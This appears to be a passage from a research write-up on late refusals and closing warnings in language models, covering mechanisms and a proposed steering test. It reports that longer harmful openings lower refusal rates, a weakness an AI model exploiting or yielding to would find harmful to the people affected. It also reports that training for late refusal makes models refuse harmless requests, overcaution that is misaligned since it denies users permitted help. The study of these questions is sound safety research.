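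Later work suggests that late refusals are rarer than we would expect from models' ability to detect harm. Zhang and colleagues found that models refused less often when given longer harmful openings. Inserting the marker for the assistant's turn restored refusal rates to nearly 100% at every length they tested, so a model's failure to refuse late is weak evidence that it missed the harm.

Developers can also train models to refuse late. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, which often made the models more resistant to attacks. But a late refusal from a model trained this way could be a learned habit, and the training can also make a model refuse harmless material. Xue and colleagues tested a related method on Llama 2, with examples that briefly comply before refusing. The model's refusal rate for harmless fragments of the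 training requests rose from 22% to 67%. These were refusals of whole requests, so the experiment doesn't show what would trigger a refusal partway through an answer.

### Whether late refusals and closing warnings share a cause

Haiku's refusal included the remark that giving detailed instructions would be "unethical and potentially illegal". The same remark would have been a caveat if the model had then supplied the details, so refusals and caveats could plausibly share a cause. Features that represent harmful requests could make a contrasting sentence likely, and other influences could determine whether the model then withholds the rest of the answer. Chua and colleagues found a refusal signal that rose too late to change an answer, which fits this account.

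But the internal evidence from Haiku suggests more than one mechanism, even for refusals. One group of features made "However" more likely, while another suppressed it and favoured a direct refusal beginning with "I". A closing warning such as "please use this responsibly" might depend on neither group.

A late refusal has to overcome the model's tendency to continue an unfinished answer, while a closing warning comes after the model has supplied everything the user wanted. A weak harm signal might therefore be enough to produce a warning but not a refusal. Also, many ordinary answers end with a reminder, but few contain a refusal in the middle. So unless a model was specially trained to refuse late, a late refusal is better evidence than a closing warning that the model is responding to the content.

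Researchers could use steering to test whether late refusals and warnings share a cause, by weakening the harm signal and counting both. If both became rarer, that would support a shared cause. If only the refusals became rarer, and similar warnings also appeared at the end of harmless answers on the same subject, the warnings would look more like a habitual way of ending answers on that subject.
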